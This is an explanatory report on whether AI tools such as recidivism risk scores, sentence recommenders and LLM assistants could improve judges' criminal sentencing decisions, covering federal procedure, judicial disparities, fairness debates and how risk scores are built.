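# Whether AI Can Improve Judges' Decisions in Criminal Sentencing

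## How a criminal sentence is decided and where AI enters

In criminal sentencing, a court sets the punishment for someone who has pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. A judge usually decides the sentence within limits set by the legislature, and must weigh the seriousness of the crime, the person's past and what the person may do next. Courts now use or test software for parts of this work. Some programs estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, some propose a sentence, and some help the judge find law, summarise papers and write. People commonly call all of these programs AI, though many do little more than add up points. Whether they improve sentencing depends on how well judges do without them, so this report first describes the ordinary procedure and its known faults.

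### One case from conviction to appeal

The American federal courts are a useful example because their procedure is unusually explicit. In 2024 they sentenced about 62,000 people for felonies and the more serious misdemeanours. They use sentencing guidelines, which are official rules that recommend a range of sentences based on the offence and the person's criminal record. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an expert agency within the judicial branch, writes the guidelines. State courts handle far more cases under rules that vary widely, and some have no such guidelines.

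The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025) uses a hypothetical bank robbery to show how a federal sentence is decided. A man takes $25,000 from a bank while brandishing a toy gun. He has recruited a driver under eighteen, and he is on probation for a drug offence. He pleads guilty, as about 97% of convicted federal defendants do. The statute allows anything from no prison time to 20 years.

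A probation officer interviews him, investigates the offence and his background, and writes a pre-sentence report for the judge to read before the hearing. The report includes a proposed guideline calculation. Robbery starts at level 20. The officer adds two levels because the victim was a bank, three for the weapon (a toy that closely resembles a real gun counts), one because the loss exceeded $20,000 (even though the bank got the money back), two for directing an accomplice and two for using a minor. The officer then subtracts three for the guilty plea, which leaves 27. His drug conviction and the fact that he was on probation put him in criminal history category II; an assault conviction is too old to count. For level 27 and category II, the Commission's table gives a range of 78 to 97 months. Congress wanted such ranges to be narrow, so the top may exceed the bottom by no more than 25%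 or six months, whichever is greater, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix B Part II* (2025).

These figures depend on thresholds that the Commission revises. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, raise the loss threshold for robbery to $25,000 to account for inflation. The same robber is now at level 26, which has a lower range. A program trained on sentences passed before that date would have learned the old threshold.

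Both sides receive the report at least 35 days before the hearing and have 14 days to object, according to a timeline from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. A week before the hearing, the officer sends the judge the report and any unresolved objections, and may add a confidential recommendation. At the hearing, the defendant, both lawyers and any victim may speak. Trial rules of evidence do not apply, so the judge may rely on hearsay if it seems reliable enough. The judge must rule on each disputed point that will affect the sentence, and ordinarily needs to find only that a disputed fact is more likely than not to be true.

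The judge starts with the guideline range, which has been advisory since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005). After calculating the range correctly, the judge considers factors listed in the sentencing statute, including the circumstances of the offence, the defendant's history and character, and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary". The judge announces it in court and fills in a statement of reasons, which most districts keep under seal.

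The defendant then has 14 days to file a notice of appeal. The appeal court checks whether the judge calculated the range properly and dealt with the parties' serious arguments, and then whether the sentence's length was reasonable. It largely defers to the judge on length, so a miscalculated range is much easier to correct than a harsh decision about length.

### What a sentence is for

The statute gives the judge four purposes for a sentence. Deserved punishment is based on the crime already committed and the offender's blame for it. Deterrence means discouraging this offender and others from similar crimes. Incapacitation means keeping a dangerous person where he cannot hurt the public. Rehabilitation means changing the person, for example through treatment or training, so that he does not offend again.

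The purposes of sentencing often support different sentences. Many people would blame a 19-year-old defendant less than a 40-year-old for the same act because the younger defendant is immature. Yet young offenders reoffend more often, so a judge concerned with protecting the public has a reason to hold him longer. Data cannot settle which purpose should take priority. A prediction of reoffending is relevant to incapacitation and has some use in choosing treatment, but it does not measure blame or show whether prison would make this person more or less likely to offend.

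### How judges do without AI

Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge receives roughly the same mix of crimes and defendants, so a lasting difference in average sentences comes from the judges themselves. Researchers have used random assignment for decades to study these differences.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who sentenced them. While the guidelines were binding, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (roughly, harsher than five colleagues in six) added 2.6 months to the sentence. After *Booker* and two further rulings in 2007 that loosened appeal courts' control over sentences, it added 5.3 months. The earlier studies that Yang cites also found that judges differed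 less under the guidelines than before them. One put the expected difference between two judges at 17% of sentence length just before the guidelines took hold and 11% in the years after. Another found that the judge's identity explained only 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% under them.

Later figures show that sentencing has not returned to its earlier uniformity. In 30 large cities, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) found that the average spread between judges in the same city, on an index that compares each judge with the city's average, rose from 18.2 in the years just after *Booker* to 27.6 in the period ending in 2017. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records, compared judges' median prison sentences in 159 courthouses. Half the courthouses had gaps of 16 months or more, five had gaps of more than 60 months, and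 seven had none. Raw gaps like these reflect the most unusual judges in a courthouse and some chance differences in caseload, so Yang's estimate is a better guide to how much the judge affects an ordinary defendant's sentence.

Binding rules made judges' sentences more alike without AI, but judges did not like them. In a 2010 survey that Yang reports, 75% of federal district judges thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Any AI system meant to make sentencing more consistent has to be compared with binding rules, which are cheaper, as well as with unguided judges.

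*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how individual judges make bail decisions, using 22,361 cases before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between releasing an accused person on a personal bond and requiring cash bail. This pretrial decision differs from sentencing, but the method would work for sentencing too. The researchers fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's past rulings. Each tree was a chain of a few yes-or-no questions about factors such as age and pending cases. After the researchers excluded the cases that no good tree could explain, the trees reproduced between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions. Each magistrate was fairly consistent, but the rules differed from one magistrate to another. Similar cases got the same result 76% of the time when the same magistrate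 heard them, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger.

The cases set aside made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's caseload. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every one to a clerical error, charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had entered in a database. A departure from the formula may therefore look arbitrary in the data but have a factual basis.

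Psychologists have tested judges for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen, even one with little bearing on the question. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists several experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring and other biases when they decided cases described on paper, and an archival study of sentencing with similar findings. A paper case lets the researcher change one number and keep everything else the same, but it leaves out the hearing, the lawyers and the prospect of an appeal. The existence of the effect is therefore better established than its size in court. Anchoring also matters for any AI that produces a number, because the judge will see that number before choosing a sentence, just as the judge now sees the guideline range and the prosecutor's request.

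Judges are not especially good at predicting what defendants will do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of New York City bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who used a statistical model to estimate each defendant's risk of misconduct on release, chiefly failure to return to court. Judges released people with an estimated risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with an estimated risk of 48%. They seemed to put too much weight on the current charge, so they misjudged risky people with minor charges as safe and safe people with serious charges as risky. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so such comparisons always rest partly on assumptions.

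The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) is the largest recent analysis of sentencing by race and gender, covering 309,411 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. After adjusting for the offence, the guideline calculation, criminal history and other recorded factors, the Commission found that Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer. Women's sentences were 29.2% shorter than men's. Much of the racial gap among men arose from the choice between probation and prison. Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to receive probation, and among men sent to prison, their sentences were 4.7% longer. The Commission had no usable data on the decisions of police and prosecutors, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to judges.

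The adjustment also does not show that the guidelines are neutral in effect. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023), an analysis of more than half a million records, puts the raw gap at about 19 months for Black defendants and attributes nearly 17 of those months to demographic factors and elements of the guidelines. Judges who all applied the guidelines the same way could leave much of that gap in place, and so could a machine that copied them.

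The case for helping judges does not depend on the disputed "hungry judge" finding, which popular accounts often cite. In that study, Israeli parole boards granted more requests just after a meal break. Critics have objected that the cases did not come up in random order, so the pattern may reflect scheduling as much as appetite.

### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Researchers call reoffending recidivism and usually measure it as a new arrest or conviction. To produce the score, someone records facts such as age, prior convictions and employment, and a program weights and combines them. Cut-off points then turn the result into a label such as low, medium or high risk. The judge may receive the score along with the pre-sentence report.

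COMPAS, made by the American company equivant (formerly Northpointe), is the best-known risk assessment tool, partly because of a long dispute over whether it is biased against Black defendants. The LSI-R, an interview-based tool that grew out of clinical psychology in the 1990s, is among the most widely used in the world. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use OASys, the Offender Assessment System, to estimate the chance of reconviction and the risk of serious harm, and to plan supervision.

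Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most instruments in use follow the older, actuarial approach, in which researchers choose the form of the equation and use past cases to set or check the weights. They could identify only one advanced system in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that uses machine learning, in which a program searches data for the pattern that predicts best. Equivant discloses little about how COMPAS works, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to a weighted sum. Evidence about risk scores therefore mostly concerns short formulas applied to a limited set of recorded facts, and we can infer little from it about what a modern language model would do with a defendant's file.

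Other systems suggest a sentence. They take the facts of a case and return a prison term, a range, or a choice between prison and probation. Some look for similar past cases, while others use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read case material and write answers. A system built on past cases learns what judges have done, which may not be what they should have done. The decision trees that Manchanda and colleagues fitted to the Houston magistrates' decisions are small models of this kind, although the team built them to study the magistrates, not to advise them.

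Generative assistants use LLMs for tasks that support the sentencing decision, and some judges already use them. In the robbery case, an assistant might summarise the pre-sentence report, look for rulings on toy guns or draft the statement of reasons. It can affect the sentence without proposing one. If the summary omits that the robber had lost his job the week before, the judge may never weigh it.

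### What would count as an improvement

Claims that AI will "enhance" sentencing mean little unless they specify what should improve. Six tests cover most of what courts and defendants care about, and a system can pass one while failing another.

Accuracy is easiest to define for a risk score, because the score can be compared with who later reoffends, at least among people who are not in custody. An assistant is accurate if the cases it cites exist and its summary matches the file. No later event can prove that a proposed sentence was right. Proposed sentences can be checked for consistency, meaning that similar cases receive similar sentences regardless of the judge or the defendant's race or sex, but consistent sentences can still be unjust.

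A competing aim is what lawyers call individualized justice, the requirement that a sentence reflect the person's act, blame and circumstances, and not only traits shared with others. The unexplained bail cases in Houston show how much of this information may be missing from the database.

Reasons matter because an appeal court, a lawyer or the public may want to check them. In the robbery case, anyone with the file can see how many levels each fact added, and can argue that the toy gun should not have counted. The defendant has closely related rights to see the material in time, to dispute it, to have the judge rule on the dispute and to appeal. A score that nobody can explain weakens both the reasons and these rights, even if it is accurate.

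Each of these tests should compare judges who have the system with judges who do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better once they have it. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next, because a judge may ignore sound advice or follow bad advice.

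The sixth test is whether the system saves time or money. Courts with heavy caseloads have good reason to care about this, but any estimate of the savings has to account for the hours that judges, probation officers and defence lawyers spend checking its output.

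## Deciding what the AI system is for

A court needs to decide what a system is for before anyone designs or buys it. That purpose determines which past cases the developers need, what they should predict, where they should set a cut-off and which mistakes they should try hardest to avoid. Virginia used risk scores for two purposes in the early 2000s, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a score below the cut-off led to a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence served outside jail or prison. For sex offenders, a score above the cut-off raised the top of the recommended range. Overestimating risk could deny a nonviolent offender the chance to avoid prison and expose a sex offender to a longer sentence.

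The purpose of a tool may matter more than which product a court chooses. In *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, Skeem and Monahan found little evidence that any one validated instrument predicts violence better than another. They advise choosing an instrument based on whether the aim is to assess a person's risk or to reduce it. *Risk Redux* (Monahan and Skeem, 2013) explains that "risk" also has several meanings in sentencing. Someone who is very likely to be caught with drugs again may be very unlikely to hurt anyone, so a court that cares about violence should not buy a tool that predicts new arrests for any offense.

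### Five possible jobs

| Job | Purpose it serves | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Find low-risk people for diversion | Sparing people prison where public safety does not require it; sometimes rehabilitation | Victims of people wrongly rated low risk; defendants wrongly passed over |
| Justify longer sentences for high-risk people | Incapacitation | People who serve extra time but would not have reoffended; victims of people whom the tool missed |
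| Show what similar cases received | Equal treatment | Defendants compared with the wrong cases, or with unjust past sentences |
| Match people to treatment | Rehabilitation | People who get the wrong programme or needless conditions, and those who miss a place |
| Find past sentences to review | Desert and equal treatment | Prisoners whom the search misses; lawyers who spend time on weak cases |

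Diversion could affect many people. *Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021) cites an audit of prisons in three states, which estimated that about half the prisoners would go free if danger to the community were the only reason to hold them. But judges have a personal reason to be cautious. Many of those Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Newspapers may report a crime by someone a judge released, but nobody can observe that a person in prison would not have reoffended.

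Many reformers prefer a tool that can only shorten sentences. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, doubts that a court can enforce this limit. A judge who sees a high score cannot easily ignore it. If the court withholds the score until the judge has chosen a provisional sentence, the judge may set that sentence higher, expecting to reduce it later if the defendant is low-risk. Many scores are also simple enough for prosecutors to calculate themselves.

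Starr also objects that such tools offer leniency mainly to people who already have advantages. Missouri's instrument scored people from −8 to 7, and higher was better. A 20-year-old who had left high school early and had no job lost six points for those facts alone, so she could never score above 1, or "average" risk, even with no criminal record and a relatively minor offence.

A risk score also does not show how extra years in prison would change what a defendant does, which is a problem when it is used to give high-risk people longer sentences. Starr cites a study by the economist Ilyana Kuziemko in which longer sentences reduced reoffending after release among older offenders but slightly increased it among younger ones. The study did not count the crimes that prison prevents while someone is inside. Even so, when a defendant's score is high because of youth, it is a poor guide to whether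 a longer sentence will work.

A system can show a judge what sentences similar cases received without predicting anything about the defendant. For example, it can show her that colleagues usually give four years where she was about to give seven. Someone must first decide what makes cases similar, and that decision can determine the result. If the designers match cases on criminal record, and police have arrested one group more often for the same conduct, the comparison will make harsher sentences for that group look normal.

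Critics of prediction find it easiest to accept AI that helps choose treatment. Starr, who opposes using poverty or sex to set prison terms, considers it more defensible to use risk and needs assessments to assign people to job training, drug testing or other programmes. Some of these assessments at least address what a person would gain from a particular programme. The stakes are usually lower too, although a person who breaks a burdensome condition may end up in prison. Choosing treatment requires different information from the system's other possible uses. Age at first arrest may predict reoffending, but no programme can change it, whereas a drug problem can be treated.

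### When prediction conflicts with blame

A sentence based on desert, the punishment a person deserves for a crime, can differ from one based on the risk that the person will commit another. Youth is the clearest case, because many people would blame a 19-year-old less than an older offender, even though offenders his age reoffend more.

Risk scores can give youth more weight than judges realise. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, examined the COMPAS scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They had no access to the formula, so they tested how well facts about the defendants predicted the violence score. Age alone explained 57% of the variation between scores, while current charges and criminal history together explained about 20%. Some of the effect of age may come from employment, which the data did not include.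 Age explained 27% of the variation in the score for reoffending of any kind. They also report that 18-year-olds had violence scores twice as high as 40-year-olds on average, but this ratio is less meaningful than it seems because they had added five points to every score to avoid negative numbers.

A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may take them as a comment on the defendant's character, even if youth accounts for most of the score. Knowing that would let the judge weigh the score against the defendant's immaturity. Stevenson and Slobogin compare this with *Huckaby v. Florida*, a death penalty case from 1977. The trial judge accepted that mental illness had reduced Huckaby's blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the crime was so brutal. The state's supreme court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the illness had caused the brutality, and the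 same fact could not both lessen his blame and increase it.

Judges disagreed about how youth should affect a sentence long before they had risk scores. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, of which 57% found longer sentences for younger offenders and 40% found shorter ones. Virginia's judges were often lenient toward young defendants whom the state's tool had rated high risk. A developer may count such decisions as prediction errors even if the judge understood the risk but cared more about how much the defendant was to blame.

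A score may also change how much judges care about risk. Starr gave 83 criminal law students two theft cases, each involving jewellery worth $100,000. Robert, a married executive, had planned his thefts and replaced the jewels with fakes. William, an unemployed 21-year-old, had grabbed the jewellery on impulse from an open case. All the students read the same facts, but about half also saw scores that rated Robert low risk and William moderate to high. Without the scores, 17 of 43 students gave Robert the longer sentence and 13 gave it to William. With them, 8 of 40 chose Robert and 23 chose William. The scores raised William's sentence by about 20 months relative to Robert's, and the average sentence was five years. Starr calls the result tentative, and it comes from students reading a few paragraphs rather than judges at a hearing. Still, it suggests that seeing a score can shift attention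 from blame to risk even when the score adds no new facts about the defendant.

### Using risk within limits set by desert

Many scholars respond to this conflict with limiting retributivism, a theory that Norval Morris set out in *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974). What the offender deserves sets the highest and lowest acceptable punishments for a crime, and the court chooses within that range for other reasons, such as public safety. Morris added that the state should punish no more than its purposes require. Minnesota adopted guidelines with a similar approach in 1980. The American Law Institute's 2017 revision of its model sentencing code would let judges consider an offender's risk of reoffending if the tool used to assess it is reliable enough.

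The wider the range, the more a risk score can influence the sentence. The legal theorists Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth would allow variations of only 5% to 10% (three to six months on a five-year sentence), and never to prevent future crime. Minnesota's ranges span about 20 months for lesser felonies and 120 months for the most serious. Slobogin proposes three to ten years for armed robbery and one to three for burglary. Under his proposal, a parole board would decide when to release each person, but would have to do so after the minimum unless a risk tool showed a high risk of violent crime.

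Slobogin defends these wide ranges by arguing that people cannot agree on what a crime deserves. In a study with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, participants chose punishments for twelve crimes. Even without the most extreme answers, the sentences ranged from nothing to four years for stealing a pie, and from one day in jail to execution for a death caused by escaped pit bulls. But disagreement between people does not show that any one of them would accept the whole range. Someone who thinks three years is right for an armed robbery may regard ten as a serious injustice.

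Wide ranges also fail to resolve the problem of youth. Slobogin would allow lower limits for young offenders, which would limit how much time they could lose because of their age. But if a legislature cut both ends of the armed robbery range by a third for them, a 19-year-old whom the board continued to rate as dangerous could still serve six years and eight months. That is more than twice the three years that a low-risk 40-year-old would serve for the same robbery, although most people would blame the older man more.

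Criminal history can be counted twice. In the federal bank robbery case, the defendant's record had already helped determine his range of 78 to 97 months. If the judge then used a risk score to choose a sentence near the top, the same drug conviction could count again. Slobogin would avoid this by letting earlier crimes affect risk only through the score and by leaving decisions about blame to the legislature, but neither safeguard is in place when a court adds a score to existing guidelines.

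Limiting retributivism therefore justifies some use of risk scores, but much less than its popularity might suggest. It is most convincing when the sentencing range is narrow and everyone starts at the bottom, because a wrong prediction can then do only limited harm. But a score also makes less difference to public safety under those conditions.

### Group statistics and the individual

Another objection applies even if a court cares only about risk. In *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, Ugwudike (2025) argues that these tools estimate the risk of groups, while courts use them to sentence individuals. A defendant may then receive a sentence because he resembles other people.

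Starr uses height to show the difference between estimating a group's average and predicting one person's result. In a simulated sample of 400 people, the women's average height was 64.9 inches, with a margin of error from 64.5 to 65.3. Just 13.5% of the women had heights within that margin. A range that was 95% likely to include the next woman's height would run from 59.5 to 70.3 inches. A larger sample would make the estimate of the average more precise, but women's heights would vary just as much. Similarly, a risk score of 30%, with a margin of error from 25% to 35%, may describe a group of defendants well, but a judge cannot tell from it whether a particular defendant is among the 30% who will reoffend.

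The usual reply is that judges generalize too. A judge who expects an unemployed addict to return to crime is relying on other unemployed addicts, perhaps only a few she remembers. Skeem and Monahan think that instruments based on groups are useful for assessing an individual's risk. If group evidence could never support a judgment about one person, courts would have to give up informal predictions as well as scores. Another advantage of a formula is that critics can find out which groups it uses, if the owner discloses it.

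Starr accepts that judges may rely on sex, age and poverty without admitting it, and may even give them too much weight, though no one had tested this when she wrote. But she argues that it is worse for a state to adopt such generalizations officially, and that the Supreme Court has rejected them for sex and poverty even when the statistics are accurate. This argument is stronger than her argument about averages because it concerns which facts the state may hold against someone, and better prediction would not resolve that.

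The reply also doesn't address blame. Even if a tool could predict perfectly that our bank robber would never offend again, the judge would still need to know why he robbed the bank and how he treated the minor he recruited as his driver. Individualized justice requires judges to consider those facts whether or not they predict anything.

Philosophers have disputed what standard AI should have to meet. *Sentencing and artificial intelligence* (Ryberg and Roberts, 2022) collects essays on whether courts may ethically give parts of sentencing to algorithms. One contributor, Vincent Chiao, would compare algorithms with existing judges rather than an ideal standard, since no court has ever met the ideal. In another chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar reply that we cannot recognise an improvement without knowing what we are aiming for. They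 would judge both humans and machines by whether either can make a legitimate decision.

It would be unfair to reject a tool for generalizing if judges generalize more crudely without it. But a tool that reduces reoffending by holding young people longer is an improvement only to someone who thinks safety outweighs the fact that young people are less to blame. The court has to decide openly whether it accepts that view before it compares results.

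### Reviewing sentences already imposed

AI can also help lawyers find past sentences that may be unjust. Redo.io, a California nonprofit, runs a free database, built from public records, of about 95,000 people in the state's prisons. According to its website, *AI-Powered Resentencing*, its models look for people serving excessive sentences for non-serious offences, and it recommends those cases to public defenders and prosecutors. California law lets both prosecutors and judges initiate resentencing. A mistaken suggestion wastes only some hours of a lawyer's time, because no sentence changes until a court considers the case. Someone the search misses may stay in prison without knowing that his case was screened.

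The database also supports claims under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court had required a defendant to prove deliberate discrimination in his own case. The California law lets him rely on statistics showing that people of his race received more severe charges or sentences than others in similar situations in the same county. Such claims need experts and data that many defenders cannot afford. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) reports that a state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on a statistical claim after a full evidentiary hearing. Two of those claims failed because the court rejected the expert's method and wanted examples of people treated differently for similar conduct.

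Komarla, who founded Redo.io, describes how a lawyer might use it to investigate whether Black people convicted of robbery in one county received extra prison time for firearms more often than others. The lawyer chooses the comparison group and may exclude people with certain prior convictions. Ordinary software then does the calculations, because general-purpose LLMs scored only 58% on a test of statistical reasoning, and an LLM explains the results in a report. Suppose 30 of 100 Black prisoners and 20 of 100 white prisoners received the extra time. The relative risk is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. The odds ratio is (30 × 80) ÷ (70 × 20), or about 1.7. Both figures are correct, but a lawyer who told the court that Black prisoners were 70% more likely to receive the extra time, rather than 50%, would be wrong.

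To test this step, Komarla had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 30 reports. Both GPT-5-mini and people with university training in statistics scored the reports from 0 to 1.

| What the report had to do | Human markers | GPT-5-mini as marker |
|---|---|---|
| Blame disparities on the system, not on a group's criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Interpret the p-value, a measure of whether chance could explain the result | 0.84 | 0.89 |
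| Compare the statistical methods | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explain whether the samples were large and balanced enough | 0.59–0.61 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The weakest result matters most in court, because a prosecutor will attack a small sample first. We learn little from the perfect score, because the instructions had told the model to attribute disparities to the system. The human markers graded the AI's reports but wrote none of their own, so the results do not show whether the model or a statistician would do the work better. Stronger models may well score higher.

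One sample report contains a problem that the marking scheme did not cover. GPT-5-mini found that Hispanic prisoners were more likely than white prisoners to have a sentence type labelled "DSL", and concluded that this put them at a disadvantage. In California prison records, DSL normally stands for determinate sentencing law, an ordinary fixed term. The other types in the database include life sentences and longer terms for repeat offenders, so a larger share of fixed terms could mean that Hispanic prisoners received less severe sentences. A lawyer who knew the label would catch this problem quickly, but a prisoner preparing his own claim might not.

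The records also omit everyone who avoided prison. If a county gave white robbers probation and sent Black robbers to prison for identical terms, this database would show no disparity. In the federal figures, much of the racial gap among men came from the choice between probation and prison. Redo.io can help lawyers find promising cases among prisoners, but a search that finds no disparity does not show that a county treated people equally.

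### A specification for one job

A state court that chose diversion could write down that decision before asking anyone to build a tool. The numbers below are examples, and a legislature or sentencing commission would need to debate them.

1. The tool will identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who face jail or prison under the guidelines and could safely serve their sentences in the community. The court will not use it for anything else.
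2. It will estimate the chance of a conviction for a new violent felony within three years, if the person stays in the community.
3. It may use the current offence, adult convictions and age. It may not use sex, employment, education, housing, family or neighbourhood.
4. If a defendant under 25 misses the cut-off only because of age, the court will treat him as having met it. The court accepts some loss of accuracy because young people bear less blame.
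5. A person who meets the cut-off will receive diversion unless the judge gives written reasons for refusing. For everyone else the judge will receive no score, and the prosecutor may not mention one.
6. The court will accept no more than 3 new violent felony convictions for every 100 people diverted. It will also publish how many people the tool passed over who later committed no violent felony.
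7. If the share of eligible defendants going to jail or prison has not fallen after two years, the court will stop using the tool.

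## Building a risk score and testing its accuracy

A court that has decided to use diversion still needs to tell who could safely stay in the community. To build a risk score, developers gather records of people sentenced some years ago, look up which of them later reoffended, and work out which facts known at sentencing were associated with reoffending and how much weight to give each. They then apply the same weights to new defendants. The worst mistakes tend to come from early decisions about what counts as reoffending and whose records to use, and better statistics cannot correct them later.

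### Deciding what to predict

Nobody has a record of every crime a person commits, so developers predict a proxy for reoffending, usually a new arrest, charge or conviction. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a tool trained on them will rate people from heavily policed neighbourhoods as riskier for the same conduct. Testing the tool will not expose this problem, because the test also uses arrests to measure reoffending. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a partial remedy, which is to calculate how large the error in the arrest records would have to be to change a conclusion about the tool's bias.

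A conviction is better evidence than an arrest that the person committed the crime, but it comes later and still misses offences that nobody reports or solves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failing to appear in court. Predicting those outcomes helps with bail decisions but is little use at sentencing, where the court wants to know whether the person will reoffend.

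The type of crime counted and the length of follow-up also change the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used records from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 48% of defendants for some crime but only 11% for a violent one. The studies reviewed in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) measured outcomes ranging from any rearrest within 12 months to violent reoffending within ten years, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare. In 10 of the 16 main studies, researchers usually had only one state's records, so someone who moved to another state and committed a robbery there would have been counted as not reoffending.

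### Choosing the facts

Developers make many decisions before they fit any model. Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, built scores from the Police National Computer, which holds conviction records for the whole UK. They started with 1,641,775 records and kept only the most serious offence from each court date. They dropped convictions from before 2000, because older patterns might no longer hold, and from after early February 2006, to leave time for people to reoffend. They also removed 109 people whom the database listed as 111 years old. From the remaining 346,685 records they calculated facts such as age at first conviction, number of past offences and years since the last conviction. The cleaning was sensible, but the newest cases were more than 19 years old when the work appeared, so a court would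 need to test the score on recent cases before using it.

Some of the information in a risk score depends on the interviewer's judgment. The LSI-R, for example, includes a rating of how badly drinking affects a person's work, and two interviewers may rate the same person differently. Fazel and colleagues reviewed studies of this problem and found that agreement between raters mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. They found only one relevant estimate for COMPAS and none for OASys.

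Collecting more facts does not guarantee better predictions. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, showed that a formula using only age and the number of past convictions predicted almost as well as COMPAS, which they described as having 137 features. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure needs and do not enter the risk score. The correction is fair, but it does not explain why a formula with two inputs does nearly as well as a commercial product. The result is encouraging for courts that want to exclude employment, education and housing on principle, because they may lose little accuracy by doing so.

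### Turning the facts into points

A common method is logistic regression, which multiplies a person's odds of reoffending by a fixed amount for each fact. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. If p is the probability of reoffending, the model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a recorded fact and each b is its weight. A computer finds the weights that fit the past cases best.

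Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with none of the listed facts have a 10% risk, or odds of 1/9. Being under 25 multiplies the odds by 1.8, having three or more past convictions multiplies them by 3.0, and having a violent conviction multiplies them by 1.5. A 22-year-old with four convictions, none of them violent, has odds of 1/9 × 1.8 × 3.0 = 0.6. His risk is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 38%.

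Staff may have to calculate scores by hand, so developers often round the weights. Here the three multipliers become 2, 3 and 1 points, and the 22-year-old scores 5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American pretrial tool with nine factors, appears to have got its points this way. Rounding loses some detail. In this model, a 20-year-old whose only conviction was for violence has a 23% risk and a 40-year-old with three nonviolent convictions has a 25% risk, yet both score 3 points. The loss is usually tolerable and may even help. *Psychological AI* describes select-regress-and-round, a method that deliberately gives up precision to predict better. Exact weights partly reflect accidents in the old data that will not recur.

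### People whose outcomes nobody saw

Past cases show only what people did after judges released them, which also limited the New York bail study. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court or committed a new crime, the two outcomes that a pretrial tool is supposed to predict.

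The problem is especially difficult for a diversion tool because the court wants to divert people whom judges used to imprison, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved in the community. Most are eventually released, but they are older by then, and prison may have changed them for better or worse.

Developers commonly assume that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a working paper on bail in New York, shows how this assumption can fail. In its example, judges never release young defendants with a certain gang tattoo, the tattoo is a strong sign of future crime, and no database records it. Every young person in the release data therefore lacks the tattoo, so a score based on that data underestimates the risk of the tattooed defendants in jail.

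Even a database that held everything the judge saw would not always solve this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail because, if every judge imprisons a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from. The paper suggests filling some of the gaps with decisions on which experts consistently agree. That works if the experts agree because they are right, but it would also build any prejudice they share into the score.

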